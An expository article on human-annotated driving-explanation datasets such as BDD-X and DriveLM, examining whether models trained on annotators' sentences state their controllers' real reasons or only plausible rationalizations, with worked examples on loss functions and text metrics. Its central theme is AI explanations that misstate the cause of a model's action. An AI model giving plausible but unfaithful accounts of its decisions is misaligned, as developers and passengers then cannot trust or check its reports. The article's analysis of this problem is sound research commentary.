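# Human-annotated driving explanation datasets and what models trained on them learn

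## Whose reason does a driving explanation state?

A driving explanation is a sentence or label that gives a reason for a vehicle's action, such as "because the light is red". Since 2018 several research groups have published datasets that pair driving video with explanations, and engineers have used them to train neural networks that produce similar sentences about new video. They hope this will lead to self-driving cars whose behaviour passengers can follow and developers can check. Most of the reasons in these datasets come from paid annotators, usually not the drivers themselves, who watch a clip and write or choose the action and its reason.

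In a short dashboard-camera clip, a car approaches a junction and stops. The traffic light is red, and the car ahead has already stopped at the line. An annotator writes that the car stops because the light is red, and a model trained on thousands of such clips produces the same sentence. In this plausible explanation, "because" could refer to the driver's reason, the reason the annotator infers, or what determines the model's output, and these may differ.

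### Three causes behind one stop

A driver who stops at a red light may have seen it from far off and eased off the accelerator, or she may have been following the car in front and braked when its brake lights came on, hardly noticing the signal. The recording contains the camera images and often the car's speed and course, which show what she did but not why. Asking her would help only up to a point. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rationalization* that people may lack full conscious access to the reasons for their behaviour and tend to come up with a plausible account when pressed.

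Annotators work from the video alone. When they see a red light and a stationary car, they write down what would make most drivers stop. This is often a good guess, since drivers and onlookers share many traffic conventions. But annotators make it with hindsight. In BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), the first dataset discussed in the coming sections, they could run the video backwards and forwards, so they could know that the car was going to stop before they settled on a reason. It is not obvious whether that helps. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) examines whether showing a machine annotator the path the car went on to take helps it infer the real reason or only makes a known outcome easier to justify.

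The annotator also has to choose which reason to give. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car that slows down for a red light and for pedestrians on the crossing. In the clip above, either the light or the stopped car would be enough to make a sensible driver stop. One annotator might mention the light and another the car, and both would be right about the scene.

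The cause of a driving model's output is a separate question. The model computes an acceleration or a path from pixel values, sometimes with the car's recent speed, and the cause is whatever in that input changes the output. Suppose an engineer repaints a red light green in the image and the model still stops, then also erases the car ahead and the model drives on. The car was enough to stop the model without the red light. To learn whether the red light would also have been enough, the engineer has to erase the car and leave the light red. Editing only one possible cause can mislead when another would produce the same action, which often happens at junctions.

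A dataset of annotated clips records the annotator's inference about why the driver acted. No one recorded the driver's own reason during the drive, and Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) say in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, which introduced BDD-X, that their labels are often an observer's rationalizations. The dataset also could not contain the cause of a trained model's action, because the model did not exist when the annotators did their work. Two networks trained on the same clips might stop in response to different things, but the text from both would be compared with the same human-written reference.

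*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) is a partial exception. Half of its dataset comes from a simulator in which the driver is a program that follows hand-written rules. The researchers log which rules the program triggered and use that log to generate the text, so the dataset can record what caused the driver's action. A network trained on this data may still respond to something other than the recorded causes.

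### Copying the driver and copying the annotator

The controller is the part of a model that outputs the driving action (acceleration, steering or a planned path). Engineers commonly train it to imitate human drivers, a method called behavioural cloning. They give the network images from one moment of a recorded human drive, have it predict what the driver did next, and adjust its weights slightly to reduce the difference between the prediction and the recorded action. After repeating this over many hours of video, the network's predictions come close to what human drivers do in similar scenes.

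This procedure gives the network no information about why the driver acted. The network can reduce its error by using any image feature that reliably accompanies braking, whether or not that feature caused the driver to brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which the camera's view includes both the road and a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The human driver brakes for a pedestrian, but a network trained on these images can predict the braking very well from the indicator. It then fails on the road because it brakes only when the indicator is on, which happens only after the car has started braking.

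The paper supports this with experiments on video games and simulated control tasks that added the player's previous action to the network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Networks with this extra information predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but when they had to act on their own, they either needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it or never caught up. These tasks are much simpler than real driving, but *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) reports that in recent driving models, learned correlations that need not be causal frequently affect the predicted path. There is therefore good reason to doubt that a controller that brakes where people brake does so for the same reasons.

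The text generator, the part of the model that outputs the explanation, also learns by imitation, but it imitates the annotator instead of the driver. It receives the video, or features computed from it, together with the annotator's sentence, and usually learns to predict that sentence one word at a time. For example, given the video and the words "because the light is", it predicts the next word, and training raises the probability of the word the annotator wrote. Researchers then grade the finished sentences largely by their resemblance to the annotators' sentences, using word-overlap scores such as BLEU and CIDEr. Neither the controller's training data nor the text generator's contains an example of a controller's own reason.

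### Faithful, plausible, and rationalized

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that language model researchers had tended to confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful driving explanation names what caused the model's decision, while a plausible one may give a different reason that is reasonable for the scene.

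If the controller in the example stops for the car ahead, "because the light is red" is plausible but unfaithful, while "because the car ahead has stopped" is plausible and faithful. For the network that brakes on the dashboard indicator, the faithful explanation would be "because the brake indicator is on". Any passenger would take that for a malfunction, and it would score badly against a human-written reference.

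*CAuSE* (2025), which covers explaining classifiers that combine images with text, gives a similar example from outside driving. The classifier judged that a picture supported the statement "The men are fishermen", but one generator's explanation suggested that the picture did not show whether they were. This explanation contradicted the classifier's judgment, yet it was closer to what a human had written than a rival explanation that agreed with the judgment. Even an explanation that matches a model's decision can be wrong about why the model made it.

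Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a setup much like the one used in driving, where an added component learns from human explanations and then writes its own. They conclude that plausibility dominates in such a system and that faithfulness is not guaranteed. They also argue that human judges cannot rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because a judge who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. But they warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any readable explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input. It is more useful to ask how far, and in which scenes, one can rely on an explanation. For example, a driving model's text might track its decisions well at traffic lights but poorly in merging traffic.

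A rationalization is a reason supplied after the fact, without access to the process that produced the action. Ehsan and colleagues proposed rationalization as a design goal. They recorded twelve people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game *Frogger*, and used the remarks to train a network that turns the game's state and a software agent's move into a sentence like one a human player might say. The agent did not learn the game the way people do. They argued that such sentences are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand, but accepted that anyone who needs a more accurate account may also need other tools. Unlike the *Frogger* players, annotators of driving video explain a stranger's actions rather than their own.

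Kim and colleagues contrast rationalizations with what they call introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state. This distinction is about how the text is produced, so it doesn't determine whether the text is faithful, that is, whether it gives the controller's actual reason. A rationalization can be faithful by luck. If the controller did stop for the red light, a generator with no access to the controller will still often name the light, because annotators often do. Access to the internal state makes a faithful explanation less dependent on luck, though the generator can still misuse that information.

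### Five ways to connect the text with the action

The way engineers connect a model's parts determines how much information about the driving decision is available for generating the explanation. The datasets and models in the coming sections use five arrangements.

Some models trained on driving explanations have no controller. *DRAMA* (Malla, Choi and colleagues, 2023) trains a baseline model on clips of braking in Tokyo. The model takes in images, marks the object that poses the risk and describes the danger in a sentence. That sentence can be right or wrong about the street, but it can't explain the model's own driving decisions because the model doesn't make any.

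Another design gives one model two outputs that share image features. *ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses one network to condense the video into features, a second to predict control signals such as speed and course from those features, and a third to write the text from them. All three networks train together, but either output can run without the other. Sharing features makes the text and the control signals more likely to respond to the same things, but does not ensure it, because the text network can use a feature that has no weight in the control network.

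Kim and colleagues tie the text to the controller's attention, a set of weights that determine how much each region of the image contributes to the output. Their text generator either uses these weights directly or is penalized in training for departing from them, and it also receives the controller's predicted action. This narrows down which part of the image the text can be about. It helps less when a red light and a stopped car fall within the same highly weighted region, and Kim and colleagues describe attended regions only as potential causes.

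Xu and colleagues' network predicts actions and reasons together, as labels rather than sentences. It gives a yes or no for each of four actions and each of 21 fixed reasons. It can select both "traffic light" and "obstacle: car", which suits the clip above better than a sentence that names only one of them. But the network does not compute the action labels from the reason labels, so the two can disagree.

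In DriveLM, finally, the text comes before the driving decision and can influence it. A vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input and produces text) answers a series of questions about the objects in the scene, what they may do and what the car could safely do. Each answer can become part of the input for later questions, and the last steps produce a statement of the intended behaviour and then a path. Whether the text does influence the decision has to be tested. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, note that giving a reason before a manoeuvre implies both that the reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the thing it names is a relevant cause. They tested four newer driving models and found that the link between text and path was weak.

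In the lecture slides *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) rates driving models that explain themselves in language as highly interpretable but not faithful. That seems about right as a default assumption, but it is too blunt as a verdict on the whole class, because a caption model without a controller and a planner that takes its own text as input can fail in different ways.

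If the controller stops for the car ahead but the explanation gives the red light as the reason, an engineer who trusts the explanation will think that the car stops for red lights. The engineer may learn otherwise only when the car reaches a red light with no car in front. A passenger who has heard the same explanation at every junction will be just as unprepared. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that lay users may be content with simple explanations while developers want technical detail, but both groups need the stated cause to be true.

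### The main datasets

The sizes below come from the papers that introduced each dataset. DriveLM has two rows because its halves use images from different sources and text produced in different ways.

| Dataset | Year | Source of the video | Size | Form of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | 2018 | Dashboard cameras in human-driven cars | 6,984 videos (77 hours), over 26,000 actions | Free text: a description of the action and a justification |
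| BDD-OIA | 2020 | Busy scenes from BDD100K, a large dashcam collection | 22,924 clips of 5 seconds | Labels: 4 actions, 21 reasons |
| DRAMA | 2023 | Tokyo streets, at moments when the driver braked | 17,785 clips of 2 seconds | Caption built from annotators' answers, with a box around the risky object |
| DriveLM-nuScenes | 2023 | nuScenes, a public set of real driving recordings | 4,871 frames, about 91 question-answer pairs each | Linked questions and answers, mostly by annotators |
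| DriveLM-CARLA | 2023 | CARLA, a driving simulator | 64,285 frames, about 24 question-answer pairs each | Linked questions and answers, generated by rules |

These sizes are hard to compare. A BDD-X video runs for about 40 seconds and contains three or four actions, while a DriveLM frame is a single moment with dozens of questions attached. Later papers also do not always count the same way. Malla and colleagues list 11,303 scenarios for BDD-OIA, about half the number of clips that Xu and colleagues report, and Jin and colleagues put BDD-X at around 29,000 annotated behaviours.

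## BDD-X: crowd workers explain a stranger's driving

Kim and colleagues made BDD-X by having text added to existing videos from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. Each video comes with the car's speed, course and GPS position. Most show city driving, by day or night and in varied weather. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the text.

### What the workers wrote

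The task asked workers to watch a video, imagine being driving instructors, and write what the driver was doing, especially when the behaviour changed, and why. They also had to mark when each action started and ended, and could pause and rewind the video. Workers entered the action and its justification in separate boxes, because trial runs had shown that this helped workers understand the task. The researchers' picture of the form shows a dummy entry, with "The car is stopping" in one box and "Because the light is red" in the other. The researchers accepted only workers who knew US driving rules and passed a qualification test, and they inspected some of the results by hand.

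The workers produced 26,228 pairs of an action and a reason. Kim and colleagues set aside 5,588 of the 6,984 videos for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing.

One published example describes five actions by one car. It drives along "as there is nothing to impede it", moves into the right lane "because it is safe to do so", and moves back "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". It then stays in the left lane to pass the bus, and returns to the right lane because it has passed the bus and is taking the right fork. The stopping bus is a visible event that would make many drivers change lanes. "Because it is safe to do so" instead gives a condition that permitted the lane change, and it would have been just as true if the driver had stayed in her lane. The right fork is part of the driver's route, which the worker could only infer from where the car went.

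The instructor's role probably encourages annotators to give reasons that permit a manoeuvre, since an instructor judges whether a manoeuvre was proper. Such reasons are common in the dataset. The word "clear", counted in all its forms, appears 3,660 times in the explanations, often in sentences about a clear road. An engineer could test whether a trained controller acts on this kind of reason by adding an obstacle to the image, but a pass would reveal little, because any controller that works at all should respond to an obstacle in its lane.

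The most frequent word in the explanations is "traffic", with 7,486 uses, followed by "light" with 6,116 and "red" with 3,979. "Pedestrian" appears 649 times. Some workers mentioned unusual things, such as a pothole, or snow and ice on a single-lane road, but most of the text describes a small set of situations. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the explanations into 32 kinds of driving situation and found that the sentences use a limited set of grammatical patterns. A text generator that has learned the few usual reasons for each action can therefore write a reasonable sentence about many clips with little information about the particular scene.

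### The authors' defence of the labels

Kim and colleagues call these sentences post-hoc rationalizations. Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023) write in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* that the annotations give no insight into the driver's real decision-making. Kim and colleagues considered asking drivers to justify all their actions, but thought this would be hard to set up, if it was possible at all. They also state that no one can currently obtain human explanations of "what the vehicle controller was thinking", which would be the real ground truth. People can report what they would have done in the controller's place, but they can't observe its computation.

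They defend the labels by arguing that the visible scene usually shows why a driver acted. A mandatory right-turn sign explains why a driver turned right, even if nobody knows the driver's exact thoughts. The labels therefore reflect typical causes of human driving.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about drivers in general. It is weaker for any single clip, because the driver may have turned right to get home without ever reading the sign. It is weaker still for a controller, because the typical causes of human driving apply to a trained network only if the network came to depend on the same things. Imitation training does not guarantee that, as the thought experiment with the brake indicator shows. So the defence supports using BDD-X to learn how people explain driving. To learn a controller's reasons, Kim and colleagues also had to link the text to the controller, which they did using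 attention.

### Tying the text to the controller's attention

Their controller receives the four most recent video frames, shrunk to 160 by 90 pixels, along with the car's current motion and some navigational information. At that size, a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. A convolutional network, a standard network for images, divides the scene into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and describes each one with 64 numbers. An attention layer then gives each region a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The controller multiplies each region's numbers by its weight and adds up the results, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The controller then predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from this sum, its other inputs and a memory of earlier moments.

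The controller learns by imitating the human drivers. The researchers can also penalize the attention map for high entropy, which occurs when the weight is spread across the image. This sparseness penalty produces maps that concentrate on a few regions and are easier to read.

Once the controller is trained, the researchers freeze it, so the workers' sentences have no effect on how it drives. They then train the text generator on those sentences. The generator receives the frames of an action, along with the acceleration and change of course that the controller predicted, and produces the description and the explanation as one string of words with a marker between them. For each word, it can draw more heavily on some moments of the clip than on others.

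With strong alignment, the generator reuses the controller's spatial attention instead of computing its own. For each moment of the clip, it receives the controller's weighted sum, which is 64 numbers about the scene, and the two predicted control values. If the controller gave almost no weight to the pavement, the generator gets almost no information about a pedestrian standing there.

Weak alignment lets the generator compute its own attention map but penalizes it for departing from the controller's:

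$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is the controller's weight for region $i$ at time $t$, $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ is the generator's weight for the same region, and $\lambda_a$ sets how much the penalty counts in training. The sum over regions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of weights departs from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and large when the generator gives very little weight to a region that the controller weights heavily.

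Suppose there are only two regions, one with a traffic light and one with the car ahead, and the controller gives the light a weight of 0.1 and the car 0.9. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.37 if the generator weights them equally and 1.76 if it gives the light 0.9 and the car 0.1. Training therefore moves the generator's weight towards the car. The penalty applies only to the weights, so the text about the car, and whether the car is mentioned at all, still depend on what the workers wrote about similar clips.

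For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a version without the penalty, which they call the rationalization model. Its attention map is shaped only by what helps reproduce the workers' sentences. The model still receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, so it has more information about the controller's decision than an onlooker would. But these two values do not identify why the controller brakes, since a red light, a stopped car and a pedestrian can all lead to the same deceleration. Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues (2020) later designed BEEF, which explains a trajectory-predicting network by combining features of its decision with features from the perception stage.

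### Seven and a half points, and five clips

Kim and colleagues scored the generated explanations against the workers' text with CIDEr-D, a variant of the CIDEr word-overlap score, and had people judge a sample of explanations from three of the models. The table leaves out the runs with an intermediate sparseness penalty of 10.

| Version | Sparseness penalty on the controller | CIDEr-D, explanations | Explanations accepted by judges |
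|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 0 | 62.24 | not judged |
| Strongly aligned | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 0 | 64.19 | not judged |
| Weakly aligned | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The best weakly aligned model scores 7.5 points higher than the unaligned one. For comparison, two workers' explanations of the same stretch of video score 97.49 against each other. But the two models also use different controllers. The unaligned model's controller was trained without the sparseness penalty, and the weakly aligned model's was trained with a penalty of 100. When all the controllers are trained without the penalty, weak alignment raises the score by 2.2 points and strong alignment raises it by a quarter of a point.

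The remaining 5.3 points came with the sparser controller. The results table does not include an unaligned generator paired with that controller, so it is unclear how much of this gain depends on alignment. A concentrated attention map may help only a generator that has to follow it, in which case the gain would depend on alignment. The sparser controller was slightly worse at imitating human drivers. Its average error in acceleration was 2.68 metres per second squared, against 2.29 for the less sparse one.

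Giving the generator the control values may help more than alignment does. Kim and colleagues trained a video-captioning model with attention over regions and time but no control values, and it scored 52.74, about nine points below the unaligned version. The two models may differ in other respects, but a gap in this direction makes sense. A generator that receives a strong deceleration can rule out the usual reasons for speeding up, so its text will be closer to the workers' even without any information about why the controller slowed down.

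Scores at this level may be hard to reproduce. Kühn and colleagues rebuilt the strongly aligned model and trained it on the 70% of BDD-X available to them. Their version's BLEU scores were 14.82 for descriptions and 0.33 for explanations, while Kim and colleagues had reported about 32 and 7. They found no completely correct sentence in the samples they examined. They suggest that finding a cause is harder than describing an action, and that the workers phrased their reasons in very varied ways. The two teams' BLEU scores may not be strictly comparable, but missing data alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

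Kim and colleagues picked 250 stretches of video at random and asked three judges to rate each explanation from 1 (correct and specific) to 4 (major error). An explanation was accepted if at least two judges gave it a 1 or a 2. The judges read only the reason, with dots in place of the action, so that the quality of the action description would not influence them. They rejected about a third of the models' reasons. In a separate experiment, judges accepted more than 90% of the action descriptions from every version of the model.

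Of the 250 explanations, judges accepted 160 from the unaligned version, 165 from the weakly aligned one and 156 from the strongly aligned one. Weak alignment therefore beat no alignment by five clips, or two percentage points. If the true acceptance rate is around 65%, the standard error for a sample of 250 is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 250), or about three percentage points. For the difference between two independent samples, it is about 4.3 points, more than twice the observed difference.

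This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the judges rated all three versions on the same clips. A more exact estimate depends on how often the verdicts on two versions differed, but the published table gives only the totals. The five-clip difference would be the strongest evidence for weak alignment if the judges preferred it on exactly five clips and gave both versions the same verdict on the other 245. Even then, if the versions were equally good, the five disagreements would all favour one version or all favour the other one time in sixteen. The ratings therefore don't show whether alignment improves explanations.

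The strongly aligned version came last with the judges, four clips behind the unaligned one, though that difference is also too small to mean much. Kim and colleagues suspect that the controller attends to places where something important could be, such as a spot where a stop sign might stand, and that this confuses a generator with no other view of the scene. If they are right, people rated the text lower because of its close link to the controller, whose attention differs from a person's, even though that link was supposed to make the text introspective.

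### Does alignment make the text introspective?

Kim and colleagues call the aligned text introspective because its generator is restricted to the regions the controller attends to. Regions with a high attention weight can influence the controller's output, and the researchers treat regions outside the attended area as unable to. The generator should therefore write about things that could have influenced the action. They concede, however, that without a further filtering step, the highly weighted regions may include some that have no causal effect on the controller.

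Kim and Canny (2017) had already developed the filter in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, where they trained an attention-based network to steer. They point out that attention has to cover every place that might be important. Their network would attend to trees and bushes in parts of the image where road signs often stand, and later layers would determine whether a sign was there. To find the regions that affected steering, they grouped the highly weighted points into clusters, blanked out one cluster at a time in the input image, and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. They kept a cluster only if blanking it out made a difference.

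According to Kim and colleagues' summary, this filtering removed about 60% of the highly weighted pixels. The figure does not transfer directly to the 2018 controller, which also predicts acceleration and learned mostly from city driving. Kim and Canny's videos came largely from highways and excluded moments when the car was stationary. Still, the figure is large enough that an unfiltered attention map should not be treated as a list of causes. The sparseness penalty makes the map smaller, but a small map can still highlight the wrong parts of the image. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), which presents another driving network with sparse attention maps, includes examples where the maps fail to capture the correct causal behaviour.

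Kim and colleagues left the filter for future work. According to its abstract, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, a Berkeley thesis that covers both projects, presents the filter and the text generator in separate chapters. The abstract acknowledges that some attended regions are spurious, yet it describes the aligned explanations as grounded in the parts of the scene "that mattered to the controller". For the 2018 model, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the text is grounded in the parts the controller gave weight to.

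Even a filtered map would leave out causes that are not in the image. The controller also receives the car's current motion, which seems to help. Adding motion data, navigational information and three more frames to the earlier attention-based design cut the average error in acceleration from 6.87 to 2.29 metres per second squared. Kim and colleagues did not separate the contributions of these inputs, but a car that is already slowing down usually continues to, so a controller could predict much of the braking from motion alone. The faithful explanation would then be "because the car was already slowing down", which a driving instructor would not write and an attention map over the image could not show.

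The workers also explained the driver's action, which may differ from the controller's. If the driver stopped when the controller would have driven on, the generator receives the controller's prediction but is trained to give the worker's reason for stopping. Such mismatches are probably not rare, since the controller's average error of more than two metres per second squared is about as large as the deceleration in an ordinary stop.

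Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit of alignment with a clip in which the car slows down and the controller's attention covers the vehicle in front. An aligned version generates the reason "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the unaligned version, whose own attention misses that vehicle, generates "because it's turning to the right". This is better evidence for alignment than the scores are, because the aligned version's explanation mentions something the controller attended to and the other explanation left out. Showing that the explanation is faithful would require removing the vehicle from the frames and checking whether the controller still slowed down, which Kim and colleagues do not report doing.

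The same example shows a problem with the scores. Judging by the sentences Kim and colleagues print with the clip, the worker's reason appears to have been "in preparation of a turn". If so, the unaligned text is closer to the reference than the aligned text is, and would get a higher word-overlap score.

Kim and colleagues evaluate the generated text only by how closely it resembles the workers' sentences and whether human judges find it correct. They conclude that tying explanations to the controller "improves their plausibility from a human perspective", and call this a good sign. The improvement is some evidence that the controller attends to many of the things that people mention. It probably does, because if it had attended to clouds and billboards, forcing the generator to do the same should have lowered the scores. But the controller's attention map could help the generator without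 showing what caused the action. The map marks where important objects tend to be, which helps the generator guess a worker's words whether or not those objects changed the controller's output.

One would want this kind of success from a rationale, which *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) describes as "meant to sound like what a human would say in the same situation". Some descriptions of BDD-X claim more for it. XAITK's *Explainable AI self-driving controller*, the page for the 2018 model in a collection of explainable-AI software, recommends the dataset as a benchmark for the "correctness" of generated explanations. The workers' text can be used to check whether an explanation is correct about the street scene, within the limits of what they noticed, but not whether it is correct about the controller.

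Most of the 2018 team later became more critical of the approach. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) call the resulting explanations "rather 'shallow'", because they tend to mention common objects over rarer ones that may matter more, such as construction cones. They also find the attention maps too coarse to show what the model attends to, because the software enlarges a small grid to the size of the image, which blurs it. Training a generator to reproduce text in which "traffic" is more than ten times as frequent as "pedestrian" encourages it to mention traffic when the scene is unclear. If the controller braked for a construction cone, a judge who sees a queue of cars in the same clip might still accept an explanation about slow traffic.

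## Why the training loss and the text scores cannot separate a report from an imitation

Kim and colleagues used the workers' sentences both to train the text generator and to score it, so a larger run of their experiments would not have settled whether alignment made the text more faithful. This practice is still common. *DriveSafe* (Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model on reference text about the risks in DRAMA's clips and reports five older text scores alongside a newer one.

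### What the loss rewards

A training loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For the text generator, Kim and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood of the worker's words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_k \log p(o_k \mid o_{k-1}, h_k, z_k)$$

Here $o_k$ is the $k$-th word the worker wrote, $h_k$ is the generator's memory of the sentence so far, and $z_k$ is its summary of the clip, which includes the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. The generator assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss depends on the probability it assigned to the word the worker wrote. If that word was "red", assigning it a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and assigning it 0.1 adds 2.30.

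To see where this leads over a large dataset, treat each whole sentence as a single item. Let $x$ be what the generator receives about a clip, $q(y \mid x)$ the share of annotators who would write sentence $y$ given such a clip, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability the generator gives to that sentence. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

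The entropy $H(q)$ measures how much annotators vary in what they write, and training the generator cannot change it. The other term, the KL divergence also used as the attention penalty, is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the loss is lowest when the generator produces each sentence exactly as often as annotators do, and no term in the equation represents the cause of the controller's action.

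The loss can even be higher for an accurate report than for an imitation. Suppose that for clips with a red light and a stopped car, 70% of annotators name the light as the reason for stopping and 30% name the car. A generator that matches these shares has an average loss of 0.61. If the controller actually brakes only for the car, a generator that reports this, giving the car sentence a probability of 0.99 and the light sentence 0.01, has an average loss of 3.23. Further training on the annotations will move it towards the annotators' shares. If it then outputs its most probable sentence, as generators usually do, it will name the light every time.

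The full loss for BDD-X also contains the controller's imitation error and the two attention penalties, but no term compares the words with what actually caused the controller's action. Such a term would need a record of that cause for each clip. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't supply these labels, for the same reason that they can't judge faithfulness by reading.

Starting from a large pretrained language model does not remove the problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that these models produce plausible explanations by default because they learned from enormous amounts of human text. Developers then often tune them on human ratings, which rewards answers that raters find coherent. A driving model built this way has learned what people say about traffic before it is trained on any annotated clips.

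The text may still be faithful by chance, if the controller depends on the same things that annotators name. Shared features, as in ADAPT, can make this more likely. If those features contain a lot of information about the car ahead and little about the traffic light, the text will depend mostly on the car ahead, although it may not mention that car.

### Two controllers, one text generator

In a hypothetical test set of 100 clips, the human driver always stops. Annotators give the light as the reason whenever it is red, and the stopped car otherwise. A text generator has learned this rule perfectly from the video. An engineer attaches it first to controller A, which brakes only for stopped cars, and then to controller B, which brakes only for red lights.

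| Clips | What is ahead | Reason in the reference and the generated text | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Red light and stopped car | Light | Stops | Stops |
| 5 | Red light only | Light | Drives on | Stops |
| 5 | Stopped car only | Car | Stops | Drives on |

Controller A stops 95 times. In 90 of those stops the text gives the light as the reason, but the light had no effect on A, so the stated reason is true in only 5 of 95. Controller B also stops 95 times, and its stated reason is true every time. The 100 generated sentences are the same for both controllers, so both get the same perfect text scores. The driving scores can't separate them either, because each fails to stop in five clips.

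A's usual explanation is still correct about the street, which, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes, does not make it faithful.

In this example, the engineer can't fix A's text by giving the generator A's predicted action, because the video already determines what the annotator will write.

A stricter link can make the explanations less accurate. Suppose the generator receives only what A uses, which is whether there is a stopped car ahead. The reference names the light in 90 of the 95 clips with a stopped car and in all five of the others, so the light is the best guess in both cases. The generator therefore writes "because the light is red" for all 100 clips, and A's stated reason is now true in none of its 95 stops. The generator receives only the real cause but never names it, because it has learned that stopped cars usually stand at red lights.

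These numbers are extreme, but strong alignment in the BDD-X model leaves room for the same thing.

The ten clips with a single cause contain a clue. When A meets a red light with no car, the text gives a reason for stopping while the controller drives on. A researcher who compared the text with the action would notice the mismatch, but a text score leaves out the action. The other 90 clips contain no clue, so the researcher would have to edit the scene or examine the controller's internals.

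### How the scores compare two sentences

The common text scores come from other fields: BLEU and METEOR from machine translation, ROUGE from summarization, and CIDEr and SPICE from image captioning. Each compares a generated sentence with one or more references.

BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

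Here $p_n$ is the share of the generated text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The first factor lowers the score when the generated length $c$ is less than the reference length $r$.

If the reference is "because the light is red" and the generated sentence is "because the light is green", four of the five words match, as do three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.2, and the BLEU score is its fourth root, about 0.67. The sentence "since the signal has turned red" shares the words "the" and "red" with the reference but no pair of words, so $p_2$ is zero, which makes the whole score zero. Some versions of BLEU avoid this by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones.

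*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) criticizes BLEU for this behaviour and notes that BLEU's designers meant it for counts pooled over a whole test set. The METEOR score matches individual words, including synonyms and words that share a stem. It gives most weight to how much of the reference the generated sentence covers, and deducts up to half of the score when the matches are scattered. Lin's *ROUGE* describes a family of scores. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed.

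The table gives the three scores for four sentences, each compared with the reference "because the light is red". The METEOR column uses the 2005 formula and counts only identical words as matches. The ROUGE-L column gives the share of the reference that each sentence covers.

| Generated sentence | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| because the light is green | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| although the light is red | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
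| since the signal has turned red | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| because the car ahead has stopped | 0 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

All three scores are higher for the sentence with the wrong colour than for the correct paraphrase. They are also high for the sentence with "although", which turns the reason for stopping into a reason against it. The last sentence is the faithful explanation for controller A, but its BLEU score is zero.

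SPICE, by Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), uses a parser to reduce each sentence to a list of objects, attributes and relations between objects, which leaves out most of the wording. The score measures how well the two lists match. For the reference above, the list would probably contain a light and the fact that it is red. "Because the light is green" would match one of these two items and get about 0.5. "Although the light is red" would match both, since the list has no entry for "because" or "although".

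CIDEr gives more weight to unusual words. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) represent each sentence as a list of numbers, $g^n$, with one entry for every $n$-word sequence. The entry is the sequence's frequency in the sentence multiplied by $\log(|I|/d)$, where $|I|$ is the number of images and $d$ is the number of images whose references contain the sequence. The score for a sentence $c$ with references $s_1, \dots, s_m$ is the average cosine similarity between these lists:

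$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

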